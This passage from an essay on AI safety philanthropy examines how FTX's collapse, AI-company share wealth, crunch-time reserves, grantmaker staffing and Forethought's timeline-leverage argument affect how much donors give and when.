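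However, Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist giving to stay flat or grow, because many good projects now had no other funder. Its totals are therefore a poor measure of the damage. Applicants whose projects would have qualified a year earlier were turned down, even though Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, was spending as much as before.

ChatGPT launched less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, which makes the following months harder to interpret. The launch drew public attention to AI and may have brought more people into safety research. If so, more applicants would have been competing for less money after FTX's collapse. Counting only grants would show the loss of funding but not the growth of the field, which would appear in the number of applications.

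The growth in applicants can't all be due to ChatGPT. Berger wrote that the longtermist programmes had already matured enough to absorb more money, which led to higher spending in 2022. One example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. Each cohort now has around 100 people, and MATS accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort. Publicity, fear of AI and better-paid jobs could each have attracted applicants.

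### Donations from AI companies' shares

Rising technology shares have since made many donors richer. Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022 and nearly tripled in 2023. Meta makes up less of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth than some people assume, according to Open Philanthropy, but the wider recovery in technology shares would also have increased their wealth.

A newer source is the wealth of people who founded, joined or invested in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though not necessarily to AI safety. According to a Coefficient Giving job advertisement, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through gifts and investments. Coefficient Giving is unsure how much money will appear and when. Shares in private companies are hard to give away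 or sell, and a fall in AI valuations would reduce the amount available to donate.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest example. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion. It said it would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but not how much would go to each or by when. AI resilience may also cover more than what other funders call AI safety, so adding the $25 billion to a total of AI safety funding for 2025 or 2026 would be misleading.

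When AI companies succeed commercially, their shareholders can give more to AI safety even if their timelines don't change. Suppose an early employee has $100 million in shares, gives away 10% a year, and sends 40% of that to AI safety, which comes to $4 million a year. If the shares triple in value, she gives $12 million a year without changing her beliefs or the percentages she gives. AI companies' revenue is therefore a confounder here too.

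But beliefs can create the wealth itself. Someone who joined an AI laboratory in 2021 because she expected AGI soon may now be rich as a result. A comparison with changing forecasts would miss this, as it would for founders who have always expected AGI soon. FTX made the same kind of bet by investing about $500 million in Anthropic, but after its bankruptcy the proceeds went to creditors instead of safety research.

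### Why shorter timelines can reduce giving

Expecting AGI soon seems like a reason for a donor to give more now. The spending table supports this, since money left over after the critical period may be useless. When Open Philanthropy published its 20-to-50-year plan, a commenter asked why it wasn't planning to spend its AI money within five to ten years, given how much forecasts had shortened.

Open Philanthropy replied that spending much faster wouldn't obviously be justified even if the median date for transformative AI was well under 20 years away. It might want extra money for a "crunch time" shortly before AI became transformative, when it would be clearer what to do. Even a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines was some reason not to spend everything early. It would have spent faster if it had found enough strong projects, but it didn't think it had.

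The crunch-time effect can be large. For example, a hypothetical donor with $1 billion and a 20-year plan gives about $80 million a year. If she becomes certain that AGI will arrive in five years and saves four fifths of her money for the final year, she has $200 million to spend over the first four years, or $50 million a year, ignoring investment returns. Her current giving falls by more than a third, even though her timeline is 15 years shorter.

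Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a related argument about where money can do the most good. Forethought, a research organisation, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be correct. For work that prevents AI from taking control, this is

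impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. A Forethought paper accepts both points but argues that the value of a future without takeover matters too. If AI research is automated by 2027 rather than 2035, a small group is more likely to seize extreme power, and institutions have less time to respond. The paper's two authors each estimated the chances of avoiding such problems and multiplied them together. One got 21% for 2027 and 27% for 2035, and the other got 4.4% and 6.8%. On these figures, a donor would have to reduce takeover risk by about 30% to 50% more in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world to have the same impact.

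Forethought calls some of its inputs "illegible guesses" and says that making the estimates on another day could change which timeline looks best. Its practical argument about donors is more convincing. With less than two years left, donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because starting organisations and training researchers takes time. By 2035 they might also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers should concentrate on short timelines and funders on dates nearer 2035.

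Suppose a dollar reduces takeover risk twice as much in the 2035 world, and the future there is worth 1.3 times as much. The dollar then does 2.6 times as much good if that timeline is correct. A donor choosing between the two should focus on 2027 only if its probability is above

2.6 ÷ (1 + 2.6) ≈ 72%

A donor could raise her probability of the 2027 timeline from 20% to 60% and still aim her money at 2035. If she thought a dollar reduced risk equally in both scenarios, she would switch to 2027 once its probability passed 57%, so the same change in belief would move her money. Much of the disagreement about short timelines is therefore about how useful extra money would be, rather than when AI will arrive.

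Funders aiming at 2035 don't have to wait until then to spend. Forethought notes that effective altruists' resources have grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate they would multiply by two to six over eight years. That is a reason to invest the money and spend it later, but some of the growth comes from spending on recruiting and training people. Coefficient Giving favours spending early. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

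A shortage of staff can also prevent a change in beliefs from affecting total giving. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, directing $1 billion in a year would take the equivalent of 10 to 33 new grantmakers. When it hires one fewer, the money that person would have directed usually stays unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes chooses grants for another funder doubted this, and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some organisations could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, while others were waiting for someone to review them. The shortage therefore depends partly on how good Coefficient Giving chooses to require a grant to be.

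As its timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving put more effort into finding founders for organisations that didn't exist yet. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted than answering applications, so it had to close one of its open calls for proposals. Its staff thought the new work was more valuable, but the same number of people would give out less money by doing it.
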